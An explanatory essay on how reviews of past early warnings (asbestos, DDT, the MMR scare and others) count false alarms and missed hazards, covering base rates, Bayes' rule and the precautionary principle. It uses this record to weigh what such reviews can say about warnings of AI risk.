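# False alarms and missed hazards: what reviews of past early warnings found, and what they can say about AI warnings

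## What counts as a false alarm, a missed hazard and a base rate

An early warning is a public or official claim, made while the matter is still open, that a substance, product, activity or technology may cause serious harm. Some early warnings prove right but do no good. Regulators disregarded the chance that asbestos causes lung disease until researchers had proved the link, and by then it was too late to prevent much of the damage. Other warnings prove wrong, and people give up something useful or pay for protection they didn't need.

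Since 2001 several groups of researchers have reviewed past warnings to see which were right. The best-known collection is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second volume in a series the EU agency began in 2001. Most of its cases are real hazards that nobody acted on despite warnings, and *Late lessons* describes cases of needless regulation as "few and far between" by comparison. Whether this is a reason to think that warnings are usually sound, and so to put more trust in a new one, such as a warning about AI, depends on which past warnings the reviewers counted and what they were prepared to call false.

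### Four outcomes

Any suspected hazard has one of four outcomes, depending on whether someone warned of it and whether it was real.

| | Hazard real | Hazard not real |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | true warning (a) | false alarm (b) |
| **No warning** | missed hazard (c) | justified silence (d) |

Weather forecasters score their forecasts with the same table. In a tutorial by the US-based University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR, 2018), the four cells are hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives. In *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a talk from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, Greiner (2023) applies the table to regulation by treating a risk assessment like a medical test, which can be positive for a healthy patient or negative for a sick one.

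The rows can stand for whether anyone gave a warning or whether anyone acted on the hazard. Asbestos was a true warning on the first reading but a missed hazard on the second, because governments acted too late. The European Environment Agency uses the second reading and defines false negatives as "instances where early warnings existed but no preventive actions were taken". A missed hazard in this sense is a real harm that nobody acted on in time, whether or not anyone had warned of it.

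### A false finding, a false alarm and a false measure

A warning can also be false at three levels. At the first, a study reports a link that does not exist. For example, one study linked coffee drinking to pancreatic cancer, but further publications soon led researchers to judge a causal link unlikely. In 2008 Boffetta and colleagues argued that epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, is especially prone to such errors. Blair, Saracci and colleagues replied in *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* (2009) that the same weaknesses in method also hide real dangers. Suppose a fifth of a workforce is exposed to something that raises the risk of lung cancer by 50%. If a study correctly classifies only 80% of the exposed workers and 80% of the unexposed, it will show an increase of about 20%, which is hard to distinguish from no effect. Blair and colleagues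 added that, to their knowledge, health authorities never act on a single study, so a false finding need not lead to a false measure. They were defending their own field and relied on experience rather than a count, but their distinction between a finding and a measure is useful.

The public alarm lies between the two. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested an association between the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies later found none, and in 2004 ten of the study's authors withdrew their support for the findings. By then many British parents had refused the vaccine. The finding and the public alarm were both false, but no government restricted the vaccine and health agencies kept recommending it, so there was no official measure to count as false.

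In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner count government measures. They define a regulatory false positive by two conditions. First, authorities suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. A decision to study the matter further does not qualify. Second, later evidence shows with at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The phrase comes from a scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, on which high confidence begins at 67%. By this definition the vaccine scare is an "unregulated alarm" and is not counted. A reviewer who counts public alarms would put it near the top of the list, and could agree with Hansen and Tickner on every fact about the vaccine yet report a different total.

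### Three rates

Even after every case has been classified, there are several ways to calculate a rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 suspected hazards are real, and warnings are issued for 80 of the real ones and 10% of the 900 harmless ones. That makes 80 true warnings, 90 false alarms, 20 missed hazards and 810 harmless cases with no warning.

| Rate | What it divides | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm share | false warnings by all warnings, b/(a+b) | 90/170 = 53% |
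| False positive rate | false warnings by all harmless things, b/(b+d) | 90/900 = 10% |
| Miss rate | missed hazards by all real hazards, c/(a+c) | 20/100 = 20% |

More than half of the warnings in this example are false, even though the people giving them wrongly warn about only one harmless thing in ten. Harmless things outnumber real hazards nine to one, so a small error rate among them produces more warnings than a high success rate among the hazards. *Creating falseness*, a paper on statistical evidence, gives a very similar example with 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and a false positive rate of 5%. Tests then produce 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 36% of the positive findings are wrong.

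The share of warnings that are false alarms depends at least as much on the proportion of real hazards in the pool as on the skill of those who warn. If 500 of the 1,000 suspects were real, the same skill would produce 400 true warnings and 50 false ones, so 11% of the warnings would be false alarms. If only 10 were real, it would produce 8 true warnings and 99 false ones, or 93% false alarms. A high false alarm share alone is therefore poor evidence that those who warn are careless.

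Specialists mix these rates up too. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on American weather warnings, gave the "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 as 0.76, meaning that no tornado followed about three in four warnings. A false positive rate of 0.76 would instead mean that forecasters issued warnings on about three quarters of the occasions when no tornado was coming. The researchers later published a correction, *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), saying they should have written "ratio". They also reviewed 26 articles in American Meteorological Society journals that used these terms and found that 10 used them inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

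Each rate also requires a different list. The false alarm share requires a list of all warnings, and the miss rate requires a list of all real hazards. The false positive rate requires a count of the harmless things that nobody ever worried about, and hardly anyone keeps such a record outside fields such as weather forecasting. A collection of disasters that people failed to prevent fills only one cell of the table, so it can't be used to calculate any of the three rates. Hansen and Tickner confirmed four regulatory false positives among 88 alleged ones, but this is not a false alarm share of 5%, because a list of alleged false alarms is not a list of all warnings.

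### Base rates, priors and Bayes' rule

A base rate is how often something is true across a class of similar cases. In the example, it is the proportion of suspected hazards that are real, which is 10%, or (a+c)/n in the table's notation, where n is the total number of cases. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the evidence specific to it, and people usually take it from a base rate. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate the base rate.

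Bayes' rule describes how far new evidence should move a prior. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example, the odds that a suspect is a real hazard before a warning are 100 to 900, or 1 to 9. A warning follows 80% of real hazards and 10% of harmless things, so its likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the starting odds by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, a probability of 47%, which matches the direct count of 80 true warnings in 170.

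Greiner applies the same arithmetic to regulators. He imagines a risk assessment that catches 99% of real risks and clears 80% of harmless substances. If fewer than about 80% of the substances it assesses are real risks, more than 5% of the decisions to regulate will be mistaken. These figures are theoretical and don't measure how good actual risk assessments are, but they show how easily false positives arise even when most suspicions are justified.

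The base rate depends on the population rather than the test, so the choice of reference class can determine how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, a paper on communicating risk to patients, illustrates this with prenatal screening for chromosomal abnormalities. Their frequency is about 1 in 1,000 when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. A positive result from the same screening test is correct 2% of the time at age 20 and 34% of the time at age 42. The likelihood ratio works out at roughly 20 for both ages, so the whole difference comes from the base rate.

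If 90% of past warnings were true, 90% is a reasonable starting point for the probability that the next one is true. This holds only if the reviewer counted every warning, including those that came to nothing, and if the new warning comes from a similar pool of suspected hazards and rests on evidence of similar strength. The 90% already takes into account that somebody gave a warning, so that fact cannot raise the probability again. Only the particular evidence behind the new warning can do so.

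### The precautionary principle and its critics

Much of the interest in false alarms comes from a disagreement over what governments should do before the evidence is complete. The precautionary principle is the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against a serious possible harm. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, where it emerged partly in response to acid rain and the pollution of the North Sea. The most quoted wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which applies to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and covers only cost-effective measures. A stronger version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, Wisconsin, leaves out costs and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest version that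 Kaivanto discusses would stop an activity until science shows that the damage will not occur, which is a higher standard of proof than criminal courts require.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that supporters of the precautionary principle base their case partly on early warnings that regulators ignored, from which they infer that ordinary regulation is too slow. Critics also appeal to history, arguing that wide use of the principle leads governments to regulate minor or non-existent risks, so that society loses the benefits of whatever they restrict. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2019), a Washington think tank, made an early form of this argument about AI policy, objecting to proposals "too focused on preventing hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

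Sunstein (2003) argues instead, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that every course of action, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the strong version of the principle forbids every option and gives no guidance. This objection would hold even if there had never been a false alarm. The record could, however, support or refute the charge that precaution causes false alarms. Part of that charge is hardly in dispute, since a regulator who acts on weaker evidence will, other things being equal, act against more harmless things. How many more, and how much is lost as a result, are empirical questions.

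A false alarm is not always a policy mistake. According to a volume from the US National Academies, Talbot Page argued in 1978 that regulators should weigh the harm to society from wrongly clearing a dangerous substance against the harm from wrongly condemning a safe one, rather than trying to avoid only one of these errors. If a missed hazard does nine times as much harm as a needless measure, it is better to act whenever the probability of harm is above 10%. A regulator who does so may find that most of the measures were needless, even though each decision was sound. Guidance from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, likewise allows forecasters to deliberately predict a rare event too often where a miss would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. Kaivanto applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that the weak form of precaution is compatible with the weak form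 of its rival, the "innovation principle", which requires governments to fully assess how a new rule would affect innovation. In their weak forms, both principles involve weighing the harms from the two kinds of error.

### False and inflated warnings

The table of four outcomes treats a hazard as either present or absent, but few hazards are that simple. The National Academies volume criticizes Page's scheme on these grounds, because actual decisions often depend on how potent a carcinogen is and how much exposure to permit. A warning can therefore be right that a danger exists but wrong about how great it is.

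Foreign policy scholars call this a charge of threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, a collection of essays on the years after the attacks of September 2001, defines threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Its main example is the invasion of Iraq. Several of its contributors find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that people may disagree about how much concern a disinterested analysis would justify when a question is still open. Under this definition, a danger can be real and still be inflated. A study from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses Washington of exaggerating threats but grants that some of them are worth preparing for. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, takes climate change, a real hazard,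 as one of two cases in which American politicians have tried to persuade through fear.

An inflated warning presents a danger as larger, more likely or nearer than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. For example, an American research programme reported in 1996 that acid deposition, which includes acid rain, had harmed certain sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern states, while most forests were not then known to have been harmed. Someone who had warned in the 1980s that acid rain was destroying American forests in general would have exaggerated a real danger.

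A warning can also be false without being inflated, because whether it is false depends on what happens later, while whether it is inflated depends on the evidence available when it is given. The swine flu epidemic that American officials feared in 1976 never came, and Hansen and Tickner count the episode among their four false positives. But the officials believed that a major epidemic had followed every new strain of influenza, and on that evidence their fear was not obviously out of proportion.

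Reviewers differ over how to classify hazards that were real but exaggerated. Greiner quotes a 1988 definition by the philosopher Carl Cranor, under which a regulatory false positive includes a substance that authorities regulate "too stringently" for the harm it does. Hansen and Tickner require high confidence that the suspected risk was absent before they call a case a false positive, and they list acid rain among the real risks. Under Cranor's definition, acid rain could count as a false positive if the controls on it went further than the damage warranted.

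## Collections of cases chosen because of how they turned out

People who argue about early warnings draw many of their examples from two sets of case histories. The European Environment Agency published one set, in which most of the hazards were real and governments acted late or not at all. American critics of environmental regulation compiled the other, a set of scares they judged unfounded or exaggerated. In both sets, the compilers chose most of the cases for their outcomes.

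### The two volumes of *Late lessons*

The 2001 volume covers 14 hazards: overfishing, radiation, benzene, asbestos, PCBs (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals), the gases that damage the ozone layer, the synthetic hormone DES, antibiotics in animal feed, sulphur dioxide, the petrol additive MTBE, pollution of the Great Lakes, TBT (an ingredient of ship paint), growth hormones in cattle, and mad cow disease. The editors chose them from well-known hazards with enough evidence to judge how well governments had coped. They also wanted cases that mattered to both American and European readers. They left out thalidomide, lead and the Aral Sea, so the list doesn't include even all the disasters they had in mind.

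Each author answered four questions: when the first credible scientific warning appeared, what regulators and others did or failed to do and when, what the costs and benefits were, and what later decision-makers can learn. An author who starts from a known harm and looks back for the first credible warning is likely to find one, and the earlier it is, the worse the delay looks. The editors tried to limit this by asking for judgements in "the spirit of the times" rather than with hindsight.

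Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. Peter Infante, who wrote on benzene, had run the first study to follow benzene workers over time, then spent years in the US government trying to reduce their exposure. The European Environment Agency pointed out this involvement to readers and said it expected the authors, who worked unpaid, to be as objective as possible. Their experience makes the chapters detailed, but it also means some of them were judging whether governments should have listened sooner to people like themselves.

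The European Environment Agency's second volume, published in 2013, added about 20 cases, among them leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke and the pesticide DDT. The editor and an advisory board chose the topics with advice from the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists. Outside experts reviewed the chapters. This time the editors also included hazards that were still in dispute, such as mobile phones, genetically modified crops and nanotechnology, which the agency's director described in the preface as cases of "potential yet contested harm". The 34 cases in the two volumes therefore include some warnings that had not been confirmed.

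### Asbestos, from 1898 to the bans

David Gee and Morris Greenberg tell one of the longest of these histories in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume. Gee, who started the *Late lessons* project, had visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a trade union safety adviser. Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

Large-scale asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and glass-like under a microscope. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a man of 33 with lung disease who said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom. In 1906 a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles. That same year Murray told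 a British government inquiry that factories now took considerable trouble over the dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the story Murray's patient had told, and the inquiry did not recognize asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British officials ordered a proper study only in the late 1920s, after an inquest into the death of Nellie Kershaw, a worker from Rochdale, and several reports in medical journals. The study covered 363 workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in a quarter of them, including 66% of those with at least 20 years in the job and none of those with less than four. The investigators examined only people still at work, so they probably missed many of the sickest. In 1931 Britain brought in the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered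 only part of the manufacturing process and left out the people who used the products, such as insulation workers, who ran greater risks. By 1968 the authorities had brought two prosecutions under them.

Doctors also found that asbestos caused cancer. Reports of lung cancer in asbestos workers appeared from the 1930s, and Germany began to pay compensation for it in 1943. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that Rochdale workers with 20 years of exposure had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. Their employer, Turner Brothers, had asked him to do the study, and its directors tried to suppress the result. In 1960 researchers in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. All but two of the patients had been near asbestos, some only as children playing on waste dumps. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer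 took about 40 years to appear.

By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. Britain's new 1969 rules still took no account of cancer, and a researcher later calculated that one in ten workers would develop asbestosis at the dust level they allowed. Stricter limits followed in the 1980s, after a television documentary about a 47-year-old woman who had contracted mesothelioma from a few months' work at a Yorkshire plant. France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain decided on a ban in 1998, and the European Union followed in 1999, giving its members until 2005 to comply.

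Around 2000, asbestos cancers were killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain. Researchers expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years. A Dutch study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims, compared with the 52,600 expected between 1969 and 2030. Asbestos also insulated buildings against fire and improved car brakes. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* wrote that outlawing it in all circumstances would be "ludicrous", but substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s.

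Gee and Greenberg blame part of the delay on what they call the "latency lacuna". Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to develop, so evidence about any given level of dust arrives decades late. By then factories have usually reduced the dust, and their owners can say that the danger is past. Only another 20 to 40 years of illness can prove them wrong. Murray's remark in 1906 was an early example of this claim, and a study of the Rochdale factory presented in 1964 also suggested that the hazard might have gone. The healthy pensioners at the company's annual party gave false reassurance too, because workers whom asbestos had killed or disabled were not there. Deane had pointed out this error in 1898.

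The length of the delay depends on what counts as the response. The first rules came 33 years after Deane's report, and the European ban came 101 years after it. But the 101-year figure runs from a warning about lung damage to a ban justified in large part by the risk of cancer, which nobody had connected with asbestos at the time of Deane's report. For mesothelioma, the gap between the South African findings and the British ban was 38 years, which is still long enough to account for a great many deaths.

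### What the editors learned from the cases

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, a closing chapter of the 2001 volume, reports that effective action came years or decades after the warnings, and in some cases more than a century after. The editors based the lessons only on evidence from the case studies. The lessons about knowledge include monitoring health and the environment over long periods, looking for blind spots, expecting surprises, and listening to people such as workers and factory inspectors as well as scientists. Others are about decisions: regulators should compare alternatives, question a product's claimed benefits as well as its risks, stay independent of interested parties, and act on "reasonable grounds for concern" rather than wait for complete proof.

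Mad cow disease illustrates the lesson about research. British scientists identified it in 1986, but began testing whether cows passed it to their calves only in 1989, and whether a related sheep disease could infect cattle only in 1996. In the meantime, the government reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence, though scientists had not yet done the research that could have found it.

The second volume focuses more on business. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, Gee lists seven barriers to early action, starting with opposition from powerful corporations. The leaded petrol industry, for instance, held a near monopoly on research into its own product from 1925 until the 1970s. The conclusions of the agency's 2013 volume also describe a pattern called "harm expansion". Scientists first learned that lead lowers children's intelligence and later that it causes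 heart disease in adults, and they found harm from asbestos, tobacco, PCBs and radiation at lower and lower doses.

Both patterns come from hazards that turned out to be serious. If research had shown a suspected harm to be smaller than people feared, the case would probably have been left out of the collection, so the expansion of harm in these cases can't be used to predict what will happen with a new suspect. Corporate opposition is a weak sign of danger for a similar reason. A company with a safe product also has reason to fight a ban, and only a comparison with false alarms could show whether companies fight harder when the danger is real.

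The two volumes do contain some variety. Gee counts five of the 34 cases as precautionary action: the European bans on hormones in cattle and on some antibiotics in animal feed, European controls on genetically modified crops, and French bans on TBT and on the pesticide Gaucho. Acting promptly does not show that the action was justified, and the EU and the United States were openly disputing both hormones and modified crops when the first volume appeared. In three other cases regulators moved quickly once people had fallen ill. They acted on DES and vinyl chloride, an ingredient of plastics, after only a handful of patients developed very rare cancers, and on the pesticide DBCP after a few men were found to have reduced sperm counts. Asbestosis, by contrast, was easy to confuse with tuberculosis or pneumonia. The comparison suggests that delay depends partly on how readily doctors can recognize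 the harm, though three quick cases are too few to prove it.

### The call for counter-examples

The 2001 editors thought their volume should include precautions that had proved unnecessary. According to the European Environment Agency, they invited industry representatives to suggest some and discussed the suggestions in detail, but found none suitable. Some of those they consulted recommended *Facts Versus Fears*, a booklet from the American Council on Science and Health. The editors offered to print its strongest half-dozen cases, but the people who had recommended it did not take up the offer. The editors attributed this to the weakness of the cases. That left two candidates, a ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the millennium computer bug.

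The editors' first search produced no examples of needless precautions, but this is weak evidence that they are rare. The editors were looking for exceptions to their own argument, and they named neither the people they had approached nor the examples they had turned down. The second volume acknowledged the gap, and Hansen and Tickner searched the literature to fill it. They confirmed four false positives. One of these, the restriction of the sweetener saccharin, is also in *Facts Versus Fears*, a booklet that the editors knew about, yet the first search had not produced it.

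### The sceptics' collections

The most ambitious of the opposing collections is Aaron Wildavsky's *But is it true?* (1995), a 574-page book published two years after his death. Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, wanted to see whether ordinary citizens could check the science behind environmental policy. He recruited students, none of them scientists, and together they read the research on dozens of controversies, from a scare over cranberries in 1959 to global warming.

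In The New Republic's *Balance in the Earth*, the historian Alan Brinkley describes Wildavsky's standard, which was that regulators should act on the probability of harm, not its mere possibility. They should stop assuming that a chemical harmful at high doses is also harmful at very low ones, and concentrate on strong causes with obvious effects, such as smoking. By this standard, Wildavsky found no case nearly as serious as environmentalists had claimed, though he made a partial exception for the gases that damage the ozone layer. He concluded that the ban on DDT had done "more harm than good", that asbestos in schools posed no detectable danger to children, and that most hazardous waste sites had not endangered people living nearby.

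A warning could fail Wildavsky's test in several ways. A newspaper review quoted on the online bookshop NHBS's page for his book summed up his verdict on most claims of catastrophe as "mostly false, unproven, or negligible". A false claim is a false alarm, but an unproven one is still unresolved, and a negligible one may describe a real danger that somebody exaggerated. Wildavsky also found no credible evidence for fears of global warming, a verdict that later evidence has overturned. The book's last chapter rejects the precautionary principle, which is consistent with thinking that possible harm is not enough to justify precautions. A reader who accepts a lower standard of evidence could reach different verdicts from the same studies.

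*Facts Versus Fears: A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* is shorter and more combative. The American Council on Science and Health, founded in 1978, published it in 1997, and it had gone through four editions by 2004. The council says that it separates proven risks, such as cigarettes, from unfounded scares. *Panic Attack*, a hostile profile by SourceWatch, notes that the council's director of media and development, Adam Lieberman, compiled the first edition. It adds that Elizabeth Whelan, the council's head, had taken part in a public relations firm's 1990 campaign against a book about contaminated food. Like *Late lessons*, *Facts Versus Fears* was compiled by people who had a side in the disputes they were judging.

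The booklet's stated criteria are that each scare had received wide public attention and had reached "closure in terms of public and regulatory response". The compilers left out the dispute over breast implants because it was still going on. Closure here means that the public and the regulators had finished reacting, though scientists might still be studying the question. The booklet includes mobile phones, for example, which the second volume of *Late lessons* treats as an unresolved risk. The introduction also concedes that some entries involve a very small risk that somebody exaggerated, or a risk that nobody weighed against the benefits, so "unfounded" in the title does not always mean that there was no danger.

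One typical case is Red Dye No. 2, once the most widely used food colouring in the United States. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *We Have But One Thing to Fear* (1998), a think tank's digest of the booklet, says that the Food and Drug Administration began a study of the dye in the 1970s after some doubtful reports of harm. Partway through, the test groups got mixed up, which made the results worthless. Under political pressure, the agency drew conclusions from them anyway and withdrew its approval. Manufacturers switched to another red dye that had been tested much less. If this account is right, the agency had poor grounds for its decision, but that doesn't mean the dye was safe, because a spoiled study can't show whether a substance is harmful.

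DDT is a less convincing case. The National Center for Public Policy Research reports that the US Department of Agriculture decided in 1970 to phase out most uses of the pesticide after a study found tumours in mice, and that later studies found no significant link. It cites Sri Lanka as proof that the ban caused deaths, because malaria there rose from 17 cases in 1963 to 2.5 million in 1969 after spraying stopped. By these dates, the epidemic came before the American decision and could not have been caused by it. The example is still evidence that giving up DDT can be dangerous in a country with malaria.

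The booklet also blames the scares on researchers who fed huge doses to rodents and assumed that people would react the same way to tiny ones, and on public fear of synthetic chemicals, even where the same substances occur in nature. According to the booklet, whether a product survived depended less on the size of the risk than on the product's place in consumers' daily lives. If correct, this last point would apply to real hazards too, since people may be slow to give up a dangerous product that they rely on.

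### One subject on both lists

Several subjects appear in both collections, though often with a different use or exposure in view.

| Subject | European Environment Agency | American Council on Science and Health |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | dust in mines, factories and nearby homes | hair dryers; school buildings |
| DES | treatment of pregnant women | residues in beef |
| Perchloroethylene, a solvent | mains water | a school in Harlem |
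| DDT | harm from the pesticide | an unfounded scare |
| Mobile phones | possible brain tumours after long use | an unfounded scare |

Both sides could be right on the first three subjects. Asbestos killed large numbers of workers, and the small amounts in a hair dryer quite possibly killed nobody. A tally with one line for "asbestos" must either drop one of these findings or treat them as a contradiction. The two sides clearly disagree about the same thing only on DDT and mobile phones, and on phones they disagree about whether the question is settled.

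### Why neither collection gives a rate

The 2001 editors chose 14 hazards that they judged to have proved real, and the council filled its booklet with scares that it judged to be unfounded. The share of false alarms is therefore 0% in the first collection and 100% in the second, but these figures reflect only how the compilers chose their cases.

Combining the lists does not help, because their lengths depend on how hard the compilers looked and when they stopped. *Facts Versus Fears* had 20 scares in May 1997. *Sources* (1998), a notice in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, counted two dozen in the 1998 edition. Hardly any of the entries in the 2004 edition date from the months between those two editions, so most of the additions must have been older scares that the compilers had not included in 1997.

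Such lists are compatible with very different records of success. If 100 of the 1,000 suspected hazards in the earlier example were real, there were 20 missed hazards and 90 false alarms, and 53% of warnings were false. If 500 were real, there were 100 missed hazards and 50 false alarms, and 11% of warnings were false. Either way, one editor could find 14 missed hazards for a book, and another could find two dozen false alarms for a booklet. The two publications are about equally likely to exist in both scenarios (a likelihood ratio of about 1), so their existence gives no reason to prefer one scenario to the other.

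A collection does establish a minimum number of cases. If only 10 of the 1,000 suspects were real, there would be just two missed hazards, too few for a volume of 14. The two volumes of *Late lessons* thus show that regulators sometimes miss a serious danger for a long time, and the clearer cases in the sceptics' books show that they sometimes act on a mistake. Few people doubt either point, and the minimum is very low compared with the real number of suspected hazards since 1898, which is far larger than 1,000.

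Brinkley calls Wildavsky's examples selective. He points out that the book omits ordinary air and water pollution, where the dangers are beyond doubt and environmentalists had achieved a great deal. Wildavsky nevertheless concluded that the "truth value" of the environmental and safety issues of his time was "exceedingly low". To support this claim about a rate, he would have needed a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out.

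*Late lessons* has a better answer to the same objection, at least for its first volume. The European Environment Agency said its aim was to find out whether anything in these histories could help prevent or reduce future harm, "without stifling innovation or compromising science". Someone with this aim can reasonably study failures alone, as an air crash investigator does, because the purpose is to learn how things went wrong, not how often. Poul Harremoës, who chaired the editorial team, acknowledged in edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* that too much precaution "can also be expensive" because it prevents some innovation and closes off lines of research.

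In the conclusions of the second volume, the European Environment Agency goes further and argues that governments should lean towards avoiding harm even if that means more false alarms. If a warning leads to both a precaution and more research, a government can lift the precaution once the research shows that the suspected hazard is harmless, and society loses only the benefits it went without in the meantime. If the government waits and the danger is real, the damage may be permanent. The argument is strongest for irreversible harms, such as the loss of a species, and weaker where the precaution itself does lasting damage or where a ban stays in force after the evidence for it has gone. It also depends on how common false alarms are, since a policy that is worthwhile with one false alarm per real hazard may not be with fifty. The editors relied on Hansen and Tickner's audit of 88 alleged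 false alarms as evidence that they are uncommon.

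## The audit of 88 alleged false alarms

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, first reported the audit. It examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner later reported the same total and the same four cases in the 2013 volume of *Late lessons*. The 2007 article concluded that worry about false positives is not "a reasonable argument against future application of the precautionary principle". That is a lot to conclude from four cases, and it depends on where the 88 cases came from and the criteria for accepting them.

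### From search terms to verdicts

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature on health and the environment for terms such as "false positives", "over-regulation", "health scares" and "false alarms". They also followed up references, looked through websites, and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Judging by the references printed beside each case, 51 of the 88 cases came from four books. *Facts Versus Fears* supplied 28, Steven Milloy's *Junk Science Judo* (2001) supplied 15, and Wildavsky's book and Allan Mazur's *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) supplied seven each, with some cases appearing in more than one book. Two cases each rest on a single story in a Danish newspaper.

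The cases vary greatly in scope. "Pesticides" is one case, but DDT, the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and the grain fumigant ethylene dibromide are also separate cases. Second-hand smoke appears three times, for lung cancer, breast cancer and hearing problems, with a different verdict each time. Splitting or merging the cases differently would change the totals even if everyone agreed on the facts, so the individual verdicts are more informative than the percentages.

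Hansen and Tickner then checked whether each case met their two conditions for a regulatory false positive, which were that a government had taken measures and that there was later "high confidence" that the risk was absent. They defend the 67% bar for high confidence by saying that regulators often want similarly strong evidence before they act. They also point out that scientific bodies rarely declare anything harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had placed only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

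To assess the evidence, they first checked reviews by international bodies, such as the World Health Organization and the European Commission's scientific committees. If there was no recent international review, they used reviews by national bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration or Britain's Royal Society, and if there were none of those, they read the journals themselves. They tended to accept a case as a false positive if the reviews agreed that there was no risk, and to reject it if the reviews conflicted, unless they found an explanation for the conflict that most scientists in the field thought valid.

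With this procedure, Hansen and Tickner did not have to settle 88 scientific disputes on their own authority. But the rule is precautionary, because doubt counts against calling a warning false. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group critical of precaution, objected on the Cambridge Network website that "high confidence" was Hansen and Tickner's subjective judgement. This objection is largely right. Although the 67% threshold came from a published scale, Hansen and Tickner show no calculation that would place a given case above or below it.

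### Where the 88 cases ended up

| Verdict | Cases | What put a case there | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | a hazard, and people or nature exposed to it | acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | an alarm, but no government measure | MMR vaccine and autism |
| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | a different hazard from the one the critics discussed | nuclear power |
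| Trade-off between risks | 6 | a measure against one risk that could create another | nitrites in meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | a measure, and high confidence of no risk | swine flu, 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner call the 84 cases they rejected "mistaken false positives". The label suggests that whoever nominated each case was wrong, which is true of only some of them.

Hansen and Tickner give acid rain as an example of a real risk. According to two of the source books, one of them Wildavsky's, it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. But the American research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged mountain forests, and added that the damage might spread if acid deposition did not decline. Hansen and Tickner considered the existing damage enough to call the risk real. Their criterion sets no minimum size for the danger, so they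 could list a problem as real even if a critic had been roughly right to call it small.

The case of mobile phones remained undecided because the evidence was mixed. Most of the expert reviews that Hansen and Tickner consulted concluded that phones were probably harmless for the first ten years of use, but many advised some precaution because cancers can take longer than that to appear. Most of the research had tested analogue phones, which were already going out of use, and nobody had completed a study of children. Pooled data from the Nordic countries and Britain also suggested that long-term users had more brain tumours on the side of the head where they held the phone. Other undecided cases among the 32 lacked evidence, including Red Dye No. 2, whose safety study was spoiled.

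The scare over the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine is one of the 11 unregulated alarms. Some campaigners wanted governments to withdraw the vaccine, and Roger Bate, a critic of precaution, replied in 2001 that such propaganda harms and sometimes kills children. Hansen and Tickner agree that the alarm was false and reject it as a false positive only because no government acted on it. The Scientific Alliance misread this and attacked them for treating a link between the vaccine and autism as an open question. It complained, with more justification, that under their definition an environmental campaign cannot produce a false positive until a government acts on it.

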